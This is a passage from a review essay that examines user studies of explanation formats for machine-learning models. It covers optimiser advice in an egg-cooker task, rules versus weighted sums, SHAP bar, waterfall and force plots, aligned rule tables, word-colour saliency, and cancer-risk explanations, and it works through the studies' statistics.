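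The researchers deliberately set the recommended values slightly wrong to imitate a real optimiser whose output needs fine-tuning. They also designed the ranges so that picking the midpoint, or an arbitrary value inside them, would not solve the task. For the ostrich egg, their formula gives 2 minutes 52 seconds at the midpoints, well short of the 4 minutes 20 seconds needed.

But people had five trials, and a narrow range is easy to search. The paper includes one piece of advice that fits the turkey egg, which is to tune the mass between 70 and 74 and the yolk-to-white ratio between 0.6 and 0.9, and leave everything else unchanged. By the formula, a ratio of 0.7 gives a perfect egg at any mass in that range. A participant who set the mass to 72 and tried ratios of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 in turn would succeed by the second trial, without knowing how the cooker or the optimiser works.

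So the improvement shows that people do better when a system tells them which settings to change and roughly what to change them to. It is weaker evidence that people benefit from understanding the optimiser. A comparison group that got the ranges as a second recommendation, not presented as an explanation, would have helped to separate the effect of the advice from the effect of understanding.

The researchers also report no evidence of overreliance. Of the participants who succeeded, 55.7% tried only values within the given ranges, and the others explored further. But overreliance means following a system when it is wrong, and the explanations in this study were always accurate. The researchers themselves describe them as truthful.

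### How different were the three formats?

The rule list and the text were nearly the same. Both named the settings to leave alone and the settings to change, and gave the same numerical ranges. The text added a verb or two. GPT-4 wrote it from a fixed template, so it lacked the reasons, emphasis and examples that might make prose better or worse than a list. The study didn't test sentences like "the egg will overcook because the yolk ratio is too high", which might have had a different effect.

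The chart differed most from the other two formats, but it isn't clear how much information it contained. A caption in the paper states that all three formats show the same information on how to tune the settings, yet the description of the chart mentions colours, directions and bar lengths but no ranges. Bar length stood for the expected effect on the result in the egg study, rather than for the tuning range as in *Explainable Bayesian Optimization*. However, the researchers did not exclude the chart group when they counted how many successful participants stayed within "the given range", which suggests that all participants were given a range.

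The meaning of the tie depends on whether the chart included the ranges. If it didn't, its users knew which sliders to move but not where to move them, and they still needed about as few trials as everyone else. Most of the help would then have come from the labels "tune" and "do not tune" and the feedback after each trial. If the chart did include the ranges, everyone had the same few numbers to copy, and the study shows that people can copy them equally well from a chart, a list or a sentence. Either way, we can learn little from the study about explanations that people have to interpret.

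Completion time might have shown a clearer difference between the formats. In Larkin and Simon's terms, two formats can contain the same information but take different amounts of work to use, and that difference often appears in how fast people finish. Chakraborty and colleagues did not record how long people took. They argue that speed matters less in industrial tuning, where running the machine is usually the slow part. This is a fair point about factories, but the study therefore lacks one of the measures most likely to show a difference between formats.

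### Understanding and trust

The paper's summary says that explanations improve "comprehension", based on the two statements about being able to understand the recommendations and the machine. No question tested whether people could predict how a change would affect the egg. The researchers call for objective measures.

Another result from the same study gives more reason for doubt. The trust questionnaire's subscale for understanding and predictability averaged 3.3 both with and without explanations. With explanations, people agreed more strongly that they could understand the recommendations, but their average rating on this longer set of similar questions didn't change.

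Trust rose by only 2.6 points out of a possible 76. Four of the six subscales increased, each adding about 0.6 points to the total by their rounded averages. One was familiarity, which could have risen with practice alone. Another was the general tendency to trust automation, which has little to do with the cooker's explanations. The two statements directly about trusting the system account for only about a quarter of the gain.

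The on-screen wording may also have contributed. A caption in the paper calls the explanations "the recommendations of the advanced AI system". If participants saw that phrase too, some may have trusted the AI more in the second half because they thought it was a better one.

### Figures that don't add up

The researchers report average success rates of .32 without explanations and .59 with them. Both are about 10% too high. Everyone cooked three eggs in each half, so the average of the individual rates must equal the overall rate, which is .29 without explanations and .54 with them when calculated from the counts. Leaving out roughly 20 people who never cooked a perfect egg would produce this error, but the paper mentions no such exclusion. The ratio between the two conditions is almost the same either way, so the error doesn't affect the main finding, but the counts are safer to quote.

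The paper also reports a test statistic of 1.15 and a p-value of .93 for how well people felt they understood the machine, but these two numbers are inconsistent. A statistic of 1.15 would give a p-value of about .56, while 0.15 would give .93, so 1.15 is probably a typo. The difference between formats isn't significant in either case.

The more important result is the total workload, which the researchers report did not change significantly. They conclude that explanations help without adding to the workload. But the published totals appear to leave the performance scale unreversed, so they fall by only 0.7 points instead of about 6. The corrected drop favours the explanations more than the paper claims, although practice could also have lowered the workload.

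Correcting the total by reversing the performance scale does not favor any one format. It lowers the total by 6.8 points for both the chart and the rules, and by 5.7 for the text.

### Beyond the egg cooker

Chakraborty and colleagues list several limits in their study. Six settings are far fewer than an engineer may face, and they want tests with domain experts on real machines. A chart might work better with 25 settings, because a sentence naming them all would be hard to follow. Participants also used their explanation for only three eggs, and one format might be better for learning over a longer period. Nobody saw more than one format, so the study doesn't show which one people would choose. The researchers suggest letting users pick the format they like, which is reasonable for a task like this one because the study found no sign that doing so would leave them worse off.

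They also point out that participants probably had no firm expectations about which settings should matter, so the explanations had nothing to contradict. Experienced engineers do have such expectations, and one who believes a setting is crucial may want to know why the system says to leave it alone. None of the formats in the study gave a reason.

A more realistic task provides some support for the claim that explanations help with tuning. In *Explaining Bayesian Optimization by Shapley Values Facilitates Human-AI Collaboration for Exosuit Personalization*, Rodemann et al. (2025) worked on fitting back-support exosuits, which are wearable robotic devices, to individual users. Their tool explains the settings an optimiser proposes by dividing the credit among them, using the same idea from game theory as SHAP. Teams of a person and an optimiser did better with these explanations than without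 them. The study did not compare formats, so the evidence that format makes no difference to tuning still comes only from the egg cooker task.

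## Are rules or numerical weights easier to use?

The chart, rules and text in the egg study contained much the same advice. Rules and numerical weights differ more, because they describe a model in different terms and people have to apply them in different ways. In the main recent experiment comparing them, Bin Rawshan and colleagues found neither format better overall. Rules helped people more on the mushroom task while the explanation was on the screen, and weights helped more on the wine task when people worked from memory.

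### One wine, worked both ways

Take an invented model that sorts wines into Type 1 and Type 2. A wine has 11.5% alcohol, 0.4 grams per litre of acetic acid (its "vinegar taint") and 0.8 grams per litre of sulphates. A decision tree explains the model like this:

- If alcohol is 11% or more, check the vinegar taint. Below 0.6 means Type 2, and 0.6 or more means Type 1.
- If alcohol is below 11%, check the sulphates. A level of 0.7 or more means Type 2, and anything lower means Type 1.

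With a rule, the reader checks that the wine has more than 11% alcohol and a vinegar taint below 0.6, and concludes that it is Type 2. This takes two comparisons and no arithmetic. With weights, the reader multiplies each value by its weight and adds the results. A positive total means Type 2.

| Feature | Value | Weight | Value × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | 11.5 | 10 | 115 |
| Vinegar taint | 0.4 | −50 | −20 |
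| Sulphates | 0.8 | 40 | 32 |
| Fixed adjustment | | | −120 |
| Total | | | 7 |

The answer is again Type 2, but the two explanations differ on how to turn the wine into Type 1. Under the weights, the reader has to remove just over 7 points. Cutting alcohol by just over 0.7, raising vinegar taint by just over 0.14 or cutting sulphates by just over 0.175 would each be enough. Under the tree, only raising vinegar taint to 0.6 works. Cutting alcohol below 11% leads to the sulphates question, where this wine is still Type 2. Rules and weights therefore differ in content as well as form, and if one format does better in a comparison, both differences could be contributing.

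### The wine and mushroom experiment

Bin Rawshan and colleagues trained one small neural network on wines and another on mushrooms, with six features each. They fitted a decision tree to each network to produce rules, and a weighted sum to produce weights. The 340 participants, recruited through Prolific, each saw rules, weights, or a hybrid that showed one or the other at random on each trial. Some got simple versions, with two levels of questions or three weights, and others got three levels or six weights. This difference in complexity had no significant effect on the results.

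Each participant did 40 forward simulation trials and then 40 counterfactual trials, with the explanation on the screen for half of each set. Participants had to calculate the total or trace the path through the tree themselves, because the screen showed the weights but not the products or the total, and the tree did not have the right path marked. The study excluded another 300 people who failed a comprehension screening, so the results describe people who could already read this kind of explanation.

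While they could see the explanation, people using rules correctly predicted the mushroom network's output 78.7% of the time, compared with 65.6% for people using weights. Guessing would score 50% and perfect use of an explanation would score 90%, so the rules group achieved about 72% of the possible improvement over guessing and the weights group about 39%.

The researchers suggest two reasons. The mushroom tree was slightly smaller than the wine tree, and the mushroom data were less linear. A tree can express a pattern such as "a wide stem points to Type 2 only if the cap is narrow", while a weighted sum gives stem width the same effect for every mushroom. The second reason is uncertain, because the weights agreed with the network as often as the tree did on the cases chosen for the study. A poorly fitting weighted sum might do even worse on mushrooms picked at random.

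When people had to work from memory, without the explanation, the rules group's accuracy fell from 78.7% to 63.9% on mushrooms and from 74.8% to 63.9% on wine. The weights group did about as well from memory as with the explanation, and its 72.3% accuracy from memory on wine was higher than the rules group's. A small earlier study, *Interactive Summarization and Exploration of Top Aggregate Query Answers* (2018), also found that accuracy with decision trees dropped when people had to work from memory.

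The researchers conclude that people internalise weights more easily. But people who hardly used the weights would also do no worse once the weights were removed. Participants could have learned from the feedback after each forward trial that strong wines tend to be Type 2. In the mushroom task, people looking at the weights scored 65.6%, barely more than people trying to remember the tree. A group that got feedback but no explanation would have shown how much the weights added.

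In the counterfactual task on wine, people succeeded in 43.6% of trials with weights and 26.8% with rules. Success rates on mushrooms did not differ significantly. People with rules made smaller changes, probably because they had a threshold in mind and stopped just past it.

### Seven ways of reasoning

Bin Rawshan and colleagues had first asked 24 university students to think aloud while doing both tasks, to find out how people use these explanations. They found seven strategies, which the table describes and applies to the invented wine.

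| Task | Explanation | Strategy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | Weights | Rough arithmetic | Multiply and add the biggest contributions and ignore the small ones |
| Forward | Weights | Judging by eye | See that alcohol is high and counts towards Type 2, and skip the sums |
| Forward | Rules | Following the tree | 11.5 is above 11 and 0.4 is below 0.6, so Type 2 |
| Counterfactual | Weights | Reverse arithmetic | Divide the total of 7 by 50 and raise the vinegar taint by just over 0.14 |
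| Counterfactual | Weights | Adjusting by eye | Raise the vinegar taint until it seems enough |
| Counterfactual | Rules | Crossing a threshold | Move the vinegar taint past 0.6 |
| Counterfactual | Either | Repeating an earlier edit | Lower the alcohol again because it seemed right last time |

(The researchers call judging by eye "Feature Attribution", a term that normally refers to a type of explanation.)

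The strategies fail in different ways. One student compared a value with 0.56 when the threshold was 0.72, and a mistake like that can lead to the wrong branch. Judging by eye needs only a rough sense of which features matter and in which direction, so it still works when someone forgets the numbers. Reverse arithmetic needs the exact weights, and no student managed it without them. Students who crossed a threshold usually picked either the first question in the tree or the last one on the path. Picking the first is easy to remember but doesn't always work, as the invented wine shows.

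The online study may have encouraged one of these strategies. Its tutorial on weights suggested concentrating on the features with large contributions and looking for very high or low values, a shortcut close to judging by eye. The tutorial on rules explained how to follow the tree but gave no shortcut, so the weights group may have had slightly better coaching.

### How CoXAM chooses a strategy

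CoXAM, the Cognitive XAI-Adaptive Model, is the researchers' computer simulation of a person using these strategies. It has a memory for the facts in an explanation, and each fact has an activation:

Activation = ln(sum of 1/√(time since each use)) − mismatches with what the person is looking for + random noise

In CoXAM, a person recalls a fact only if its activation is above a cut-off. Suppose the cut-off is −1 and there are no mismatches or noise. A threshold that the person used 4 and 16 seconds ago has an activation of ln(0.5 + 0.25) = −0.29, so they recall it. A threshold they used only once, 16 seconds ago, has an activation of ln(0.25) = −1.39, so they have forgotten it.

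A tree contains many more such facts than a set of weights. For each question in a tree, CoXAM stores the feature, the threshold and both branches, and it stores a label for each end point. The invented wine tree requires 16 facts, while the weights require three, one for each feature.

For forward simulation, CoXAM then treats the person as gathering evidence until it is strong enough for an answer. Clear evidence, such as a total far from zero, leads to faster and more accurate answers. Reading an item adds one second and each mental calculation adds two. CoXAM weighs accuracy against time:

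Value of a strategy = chance of being right − cost per second × seconds taken

For wine, with the explanation in view, CoXAM's simulated users were right 72.1% of the time in 8.7 seconds when they followed the tree, and 75.5% of the time in 11.2 seconds when they judged weights by eye. Subtracting one percentage point per second gives judging by eye the higher score, 64.3 to 63.4, but subtracting two points per second gives following the tree the higher score, 54.7 to 53.1. This time penalty is why the simulated users mostly followed the tree in the hybrid condition, even for wine, where judging by eye was slightly more accurate.

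CoXAM learns by trial and error which strategies work well, without being given these figures in advance. It first practises on other data sets. The researchers then adjusted three settings to match each participant. For forward simulation, these were how easily the person forgot, how much they minded spending time and how noisy their judgement was.

### How well does it match real people?

CoXAM closely reproduces people's average scores. The researchers compared it with people in 12 conditions, which combined two data sets, three kinds of explanation, and whether the explanation was shown or hidden. In the forward task, the correlation was .91 and the typical error was 1.8 percentage points. In the counterfactual task, the correlation was .72 and the typical error was 5.5 points. However, the researchers had tuned CoXAM to these same trials, so the comparison doesn't test whether it can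 predict how new people will do.

CoXAM matches individual answers much less well. The researchers scored each model on how unlikely it made a person's 40 forward answers, so lower scores are better. A coin toss would score 27.7. CoXAM scored between 18.9 and 21.5, so it typically gave the person's actual answer a probability of about 60%. One of the weaker rival models, which assumed that people simply applied the weights, scored 28.0 on wine and 37.0 on mushrooms, no better than a coin toss.

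For rules on the mushroom data, a simple model that assumed people followed the decision tree but occasionally slipped did better than CoXAM once the score included a penalty for extra parameters. The published counterfactual scores omit this penalty. With it, CoXAM would score about the same in five of six comparisons as a simple model in which people pick features according to their SHAP importance.

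The researchers also did not observe which strategies the 340 participants used. CoXAM's estimate that participants repeated an earlier edit in about 43% of counterfactual trials with rules is inferred from their answers. CoXAM is also not independent evidence that trees are hard to remember, because its designers gave it more facts to recall for trees. It does offer a plausible explanation of the scores.

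The simulations also cast doubt on the large advantage of weights in the counterfactual task on wine. When simulated users saw the tree and changed an input to cross a threshold, they changed the tree's output 61.3% of the time but the network's only 33.2% of the time. When they used reverse arithmetic on the weights, they changed the weighted sum's output 57.0% of the time and the network's 47.3%. People with rules may therefore have failed largely because the tree's thresholds were in the wrong places, which would most affect users who followed the rules exactly and stopped just past a threshold. If so, the weights did better more because of their content than because they were easier to use.

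Bin Rawshan and colleagues recommend using CoXAM to form hypotheses before a study with real people, not to replace the study. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) reports that language models used as stand-in users can bypass the explanation altogether. CoXAM's strategies, by contrast, have to work from the weights or the tree.

### Why earlier studies disagreed

Researchers were getting conflicting results on rules long before 2026. *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models* (Huysmans and colleagues, 2011) compared four ways of presenting a credit-scoring model. According to *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2020), people were more accurate, faster and more confident with decision tables than with trees or either of two kinds of written rule. One kind was oblique rules, whose conditions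 combine several features in a weighted sum, such as "if twice the income minus the debt is above 30". The study is therefore mainly about how to lay out rules, and it shows that "rules" can mean several quite different things.

In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) compared rules directly with the weights from LIME, their earlier method. An anchor is a rule that, when it applies, should keep the model's output the same at least 95% of the time, whatever the other features are. For example, one rule from a model of people's incomes was that anyone who had never married and had no capital gains or losses would earn $50,000 or less. A rule gives no information about cases it doesn't apply to.

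The 26 participants, who had all taken or were taking a machine-learning course, predicted the outputs of models that estimated income and whether released prisoners would be rearrested. Participants could answer "I don't know", and the researchers measured accuracy only on cases where they made a prediction. The last column for each format below multiplies the two published figures to estimate the share of all cases that participants predicted correctly.

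| Data and explanations seen | Rules: answered | Rules: right if answered | Rules: right overall | Weights: answered | Weights: right if answered | Weights: right overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, one | 43.1% | 100.0% | 43% | 89.2% | 68.3% | 61% |
| Income, two | 62.3% | 87.4% | 54% | 78.5% | 89.9% | 71% |
| Rearrest, one | 24.6% | 97.8% | 24% | 55.4% | 98.1% | 54% |
| Rearrest, two | 45.4% | 95.8% | 43% | 63.1% | 72.9% | 46% |

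Ribeiro and colleagues concluded that rules gave people higher precision for less effort. People answered faster with rules in all four comparisons, for example in 13 seconds instead of 28.5 after seeing one explanation of the income model. But people with weights got more cases right in all four, because they attempted more of them. If everyone had tossed a coin instead of answering "I don't know", rules would have led to more correct answers in two comparisons and weights in the other two.

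There is a good argument for this scoring method. A person who confidently mispredicts a model's output doesn't understand the model, and someone who knows when a rule doesn't apply has learned something useful. But the method favours narrow rules and would be a poor guide for jobs where people must decide every case.

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested LIME weights, anchors and three other types of explanation on 32 students, who predicted a model's outputs before and after seeing explanations. The students had no "I don't know" option. The model was wrong in half the cases, so students could not do well just by knowing the true answer. On the income data, LIME raised accuracy by a significant 11.25 percentage points. The 5.01-point increase with anchors was not significant.

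This is weak evidence for weights over rules, though later papers, including the one by Bin Rawshan and colleagues, have cited it as showing that weights are better. The margin of error was nearly nine points either way for both methods, so chance could easily produce a six-point gap between them. Some conditions had as few as three complete tests. On movie reviews, neither method made much difference (1.0 points for LIME and 1.7 for anchors). When Hase and Bansal grouped the results by task instead of by type of data, the two methods helped people about equally in predicting the output for an altered case, with gains of 5.3 and 5.7 points.

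Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, found a less clear difference between the two formats. People could work out the outputs of both decision trees and logistic regression, a type of weighted sum, including for altered cases. Bin Rawshan and colleagues interpret these results as slightly favoring trees.

Differences in the task explain much of this disagreement. Ribeiro and colleagues used the same income data and neural network design as Hase and Bansal, so the data can't explain why their results differed. Whether people had to answer every case probably mattered more, as did the small samples. The kind of rule also matters. An anchor covers only some cases, while the trees in the 2026 study covered all of them, so people who could see a tree always had an answer.

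Which format is easier to use probably also depends on the data, though the evidence is thin. The wine and mushroom data differed in how linear they were, how large a tree they needed and how hard the numbers were to multiply, and any of these differences could have changed which explanation did better. Researchers could separate these effects by creating data sets that differ in only one of these ways, and by scoring people's edits against the explanation they saw as well as against the network.

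## Does it matter how a chart or rule list is drawn?

Studies that compare rules to weights change the information as well as its form. A tighter test changes only how the same numbers or rules are drawn. In the main recent experiment that did this, one popular chart of SHAP values confused people who were new to it, and a more elaborate chart did no better overall than plain bars. In an older experiment, aligning the conditions in a list of rules nearly halved the reading time on one task but hardly changed the number of right answers.

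### Three drawings of one sum

The way SHAP values add up, from the model's average prediction to the prediction for one case, is called additivity. Take an invented model of house prices in the 1970s that predicts $22,000 on average. For one house, the low crime rate adds $1,000, the high tax rate takes off $2,000 and the number of rooms adds $5,000:

22,000 + 1,000 − 2,000 + 5,000 = 26,000

The SHAP software can draw this sum in three ways:

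- In a bar chart, as in the loan example, every bar starts from the same zero line. The bars for rooms and crime point right, and the bar for tax points left.
- In a waterfall plot, the bars have the same lengths, but each starts where the last one ended. The reader begins at the bottom with the average of $22,000 and climbs through $23,000 and $21,000 to $26,000.
- In a force plot, all the contributions share one horizontal strip. The positive ones, in red, fill it from $20,000 to $26,000, and the negative ones, in blue, from $26,000 to $28,000. The colours meet at the prediction, like two teams pushing against each other.

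The waterfall and force plots both show how the contributions lead to the prediction, whereas readers of the bar chart have to work this out themselves. The force plot shows it less directly, because neither end of the strip is the average price. The reader has to find $22,000 on the scale and work out that $6,000 up and $2,000 down makes a rise of $4,000.

### The house price experiment

In *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP*, Collaris, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested all three charts on 267 people from Prolific, all with at least a bachelor's degree. The researchers trained a model to predict 1970s Boston house prices from 12 features, and explained its predictions for two houses. Each participant saw two of the three charts, one per house. The researchers varied which chart came first and which house it explained.

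Participants answered nine questions about each chart. Two tested basic understanding, such as knowing which feature contributed most. Four were about whether features had a positive or negative impact, and three were about additivity, such as the combined effect of two features. The researchers expected the waterfall and force plots to do better than the bar charts.

They analysed the answers with a logistic regression, which adds up coefficients to give a score for each combination of chart and question type. A score converts into a probability like this:

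Probability of a right answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−score))

For basic questions with a bar chart, the score is 1.94, or 87%. Switching to a force plot lowers the score by 0.74 to 1.20, or 77%. Keeping the bar chart but switching to questions about positive and negative impact lowers it from 1.94 by 2.18 to −0.24, or 44%. The rest of the table is calculated the same way. Its figures are for a typical participant and are averaged over the first and second charts.

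| Questions | Bar chart | Waterfall plot | Force plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic understanding | 87% | 88% | 77% |
| Positive or negative impact | 44% | 47% | 44% |
| Additivity | 49% | 56% | 40% |

People did worst on the basic and additivity questions when they used the force plot. They also took longer to answer the basic questions with it and rated it less informative than the bar chart. Collaris and colleagues point out that this may be partly due to its layout, which runs horizontally while the other two charts list the features vertically.

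The waterfall plot's seven-point lead over bars on additivity could easily be due to chance. The researchers chose a sample large enough to detect medium-sized differences, so they could have missed a small benefit. Even a real seven-point gain would be modest for a chart designed to display additivity.

### Why the waterfall plot helped so little

Collaris and colleagues suggest that the waterfall plot takes more mental effort to read, which cancels out the benefit of the extra information. The choice of questions may be another reason. One asked for the combined effect of two features. In the invented house, crime and rooms together add $6,000. A reader of the bar chart adds $1,000 and $5,000 to get this, and a reader of the waterfall plot has to do the same, because the bar for tax comes between them and the running total includes it. The other two additivity questions asked which features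 would lift the price above a given amount. The waterfall plot should be more useful there, since it marks the starting price.

One of those two questions was harder than necessary because it asked for a "minimal set" of features, chosen from all 12. Many people seem to have missed the word "minimal", and the researchers calculated that 52% would have been right without that requirement.

Another question asked what would happen to the predicted price if a feature increased. No chart of SHAP values can show this, so the right answer was "You cannot tell", but 91% of participants expected the price to change. A SHAP value describes only the effect of the feature's current value. In the invented loan model from earlier, a reader could tell, because every extra £1,000 of income had the same effect. The house price model combined many decision trees, so one more room might add a lot to the predicted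 price of one house and nothing to another. The researchers think participants relied on common sense, for example that more crime must lower the price. The mistake is worrying, since a homeowner could see a long bar for the number of rooms and pay for an extension.

That question was one of the four on positive and negative impact, so 44% is too low an estimate of how well people could read the direction of the bars. If at most 9% got it right, the other three questions must have averaged about 56% or more. Leaving out both problem questions did not substantially change the comparison between charts.

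### The second chart and the redesign

The force plot's disadvantage disappeared when people saw it second. The waterfall plot, when shown second, also did slightly better than bars on questions about additivity and positive and negative impact. Collaris and colleagues attribute these changes to learning, since anyone who saw a force plot second had already practised on one of the easier charts.

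This makes the second round hard to interpret. People who finished with a waterfall plot had started with bars or a force plot, while people who finished with bars had started with a waterfall or a force plot. Any difference between the two groups could come from the second chart or the first. In the first round, which avoids this problem, the waterfall plot and the bar chart did not differ significantly.

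The researchers also wondered whether SHAP's default designs made the advanced charts less effective. The waterfall plot reads from bottom to top, and the force plot puts positive contributions on the left, where most charts put negative ones. They reversed both layouts and asked 279 new participants the same questions in a second experiment.

The redesign brought no notable improvement. The force plot's disadvantage looked smaller than before, but the evidence for this was weak. Scores on the basic questions fell slightly, even for the bar chart, which was not redesigned, so the drop probably reflects a difference between the two groups of people. The experiments ran separately, so nobody was randomly assigned to the old or the new design, and differences between the groups could hide a small effect of the redesign.

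Collaris and colleagues tentatively recommend bar charts and advise against force plots. The advice is sound for people seeing these charts for the first time, but the case against force plots is weaker for people who have practised on another chart.

Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) found a smaller gap in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*. They showed each of 438 people one of six displays explaining a model's loan recommendations. Participants answered questions about what the model would decide, which feature mattered most and which features pushed towards yes or no. They averaged 39.7 correct responses with waterfall plots and 38.7 with force plots. The average was highest, at 41.2, with LIME's display, which combines bars with a table of values and a chart of the model's probabilities. All three displays used the same contributions in the same order of importance.

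Kaufman and colleagues got a clearer result when they added exact values to one of their charts. The original chart plotted how the prediction would change as each feature varied, so readers had to estimate a feature's importance from the shape of a line. In a follow-up experiment, exact values appeared when readers pointed at the chart, and comprehension rose by 0.68 standard deviations, usually considered a medium-sized effect. Some improvement was to be expected, because the values answered the quiz questions almost directly. Still, the result suggests that designers should show the numbers they want people to know.

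### Do some people need a different chart?

Collaris and colleagues expected experts to benefit more from the complex charts. They asked participants about their experience with graphs, their knowledge of AI and their "cognitive skills", but found no strong effect of any of these in the first experiment.

Across both experiments, with 546 participants in total, there were a few small effects. People who knew more about AI did slightly worse overall. People with higher cognitive scores did somewhat better on additivity questions with bars but not with waterfall plots, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

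They conclude that their recommendations apply to everyone, whatever their skills. That goes too far, because everyone in the first experiment had a degree and the follow-up recruited a similar group. The measure of cognitive skills also used statements such as "I would prefer complex to simple problems", which measure enjoyment of thinking more than ability. However, there is other evidence that expertise offers little protection. Cunha (2025), in *Producing and Evaluating Visual Representations Toward Effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, found that SHAP's charts could confuse even people with a background in statistics or mathematics.

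### Lining up a list of rules

Layout can matter more for rules, because a reader often has to search through many of them. Here are three invented rules for predicting a disease from the minerals in a person's blood:

- If calcium is high and zinc is low, the risk is high.
- If magnesium is low and calcium is high, the risk is high.
- If zinc is medium and magnesium is high, the risk is low.

The same rules can go into a table with a column for each feature:

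| Calcium | Magnesium | Zinc | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | | Low | High |
| High | Low | | High |
| | High | Medium | Low |

To find every rule about one feature, a reader has to go through every sentence in a written list but can look down a single column in a table. Yuan, Nov and Bertini (2021), in *An Exploration And Validation of Visual Factors in Understanding Classification Rule Sets*, measured how much time this saves. They used 18 rules about eight features, with up to three conditions per rule. The rules came from diabetes data, but the researchers renamed the features after minerals, such as calcium, so that participants could not rely on what they knew about diabetes.

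A control group of 73 people used an ordinary text list. Three other groups used aligned layouts, with the conditions written in words, drawn as small coloured cells, or both. In the first task, people had to find the most common prediction among rules that matched a person, for example someone with high calcium. In the second, they started from the prediction and had to find, for example, the most common magnesium value among the high-risk rules. With the text list, people took about 40 seconds per question on both tasks.

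| Aligned layout | People | Seconds saved, first task | Seconds saved, second task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 78 | 18.4 | 7.4 |
| Coloured cells | 75 | 19.4 | 11.5 |
| Both | 77 | 18.6 | 9.9 |

Accuracy changed by at most three percentage points in any comparison. On the first task it was already close to 100%, so it could hardly rise. An experiment that recorded only whether answers were right, as the egg study mostly did, would have missed nearly all of the benefit.

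Alignment accounts for most of the time saved, since the aligned words alone saved 18.4 seconds on the first task. Coloured cells saved about four more seconds on the second task. *Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021), a longer account of the experiment, argues that colour and position make it quicker to spot matching values, which the second task required. The researchers didn't test coloured cells without alignment, so the experiment can't show their effect in an ordinary list.

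The result fits the 2011 finding by Huysmans and colleagues that people did better with decision tables than with trees or written rules. The main drawback of alignment is the space it takes up. A table of 18 rules and eight features has 144 cells, and with at most three conditions per rule, at least 90 are empty.

People may also strongly prefer one wording of a rule over another, even when they understand both equally well. *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) compared four forms of rules for financial decisions, and people answered 92–100% of questions correctly with all of them. Respondents who worked in finance or risk chose a "directional" rule in 57% of assessments, while AI researchers chose "point-based" forms in 72%. The simpler forms also lost some of the model's accuracy, so the choice was not purely about presentation.

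### Coloured words

When a model classifies text, the features are usually words, and their importance is commonly shown by colour, with a deeper red behind the words that mattered more. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) found that people misread this colouring.

In one study, 50 crowd workers each saw 150 sentences and rated, from 1 to 7, how important one word in each sentence had been to a model that judged reviews as positive or negative. The researchers assigned the colours at random, so only the depth of the colour gave real information about importance.

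Colour had by far the strongest effect on the ratings, as it should. But people also rated longer words as more important, up to a length of about eight letters, and gave lower ratings to words in longer sentences. Strongly positive or negative words got higher ratings too, which suggests that people's own opinions about which words should matter influenced their ratings. One participant gave a red full stop only a 3 because it was unclear why a full stop would be important. A second experiment, with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking task, confirmed the effects of word length and sentence length.

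Schuff and colleagues then tried a bar chart. Colour highlighting covers a larger area on long words than on short ones, but bars can have the same width for every word and a scale with a fixed top and bottom. In a third experiment, 60 people rated words using both displays, this time with importance scores computed from a real model. The bars removed the effect of word length, but most of the other distortions remained. These included people's tendency to judge a word against the rest of its sentence, which the researchers had expected the bars to reduce.

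They also tried adjusting the colours, making a word paler if they expected people to overrate it and darker if they expected people to underrate it. This stopped people's ratings from drifting as the experiment went on, but introduced a new distortion related to word length.

In a follow-up, *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) reproduced the word-length effect with Wikipedia sentences and found that the colours of neighbouring words also matter. With random colours, a moderately coloured word such as "York" seemed more important if the "New" before it had a deeper colour. A deeply coloured neighbour from outside the phrase had the opposite effect. They therefore question whether explanations of text should mark importance word by word.

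## Do people understand and trust text more than charts?

Experiments comparing charts with text have had mixed results. In one, members of the public said they understood and trusted a written explanation of a cancer risk more than a SHAP chart. In another, people trusted a system that recommends learning videos more when its explanations used charts instead of text. Design quality probably explains much of the difference, because in both experiments the less trusted format had a disadvantage that a designer could have fixed.

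### One patient's cancer risk

QCancer is an algorithm that estimates the risk of cancer from facts such as a patient's age, smoking and symptoms. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (Rago, Palfi and colleagues, 2024) compared three ways of explaining its estimates. Some of the same researchers had earlier found that a chart of the algorithm's weights did not make British family doctors trust QCancer more, and they suspected the doctors had trouble understanding the chart.

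Joyce Acorn, one of the invented patients in the study, is 65 and smokes 20 cigarettes a day. She has indigestion, difficulty swallowing and a poor appetite. QCancer estimates her risk of stomach or oesophageal cancer at 31.9%.

Occlusion is a method of feature attribution that resets one feature to a baseline value, leaves the others alone and records how the prediction changes. The baseline for Joyce is a healthy woman of 40 who doesn't smoke. Without the difficulty swallowing, Joyce's risk would be only 1.1%, so that feature gets a value of 31.9 − 1.1 = 30.8 percentage points. The other values come from the same subtraction:

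| Feature | Joyce | Baseline | Risk after resetting it | Occlusion value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty swallowing | Yes | No | 1.1% | 30.8 |
| Age | 65 | 40 | 3.2% | 28.7 |
| Indigestion | Yes | No | 9.8% | 22.1 |
| Smoking | Heavy | None | 14.2% | 17.7 |
| Loss of appetite | Yes | No | 20.6% | 11.3 |
| Body mass index | 30.6 | 25 | 34.1% | −2.2 |

These values add up to 108.4 points, more than three times Joyce's whole risk. In QCancer, a symptom raises the risk much more when other risk factors are present, so removing any one feature takes away a large part of the total. SHAP values divide up the gap between Joyce's risk and the baseline woman's, so they can't add up to more than 31.9 points. Occlusion is easier to describe, but it credits each feature with effects it shares with others.

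Rago and colleagues showed occlusion values either as a chart with red and green bars or as text with one line per feature, but they showed SHAP values only as a chart. All three versions came with written instructions, so the chart versions also included some text.

The text version was not perfectly clear either. According to one line, difficulty swallowing "increased this risk by 30.793%". A reader could easily mistake this for a relative increase and conclude that Joyce's risk without the symptom would be about 24% rather than about 1%.

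### Ratings of understanding and trust

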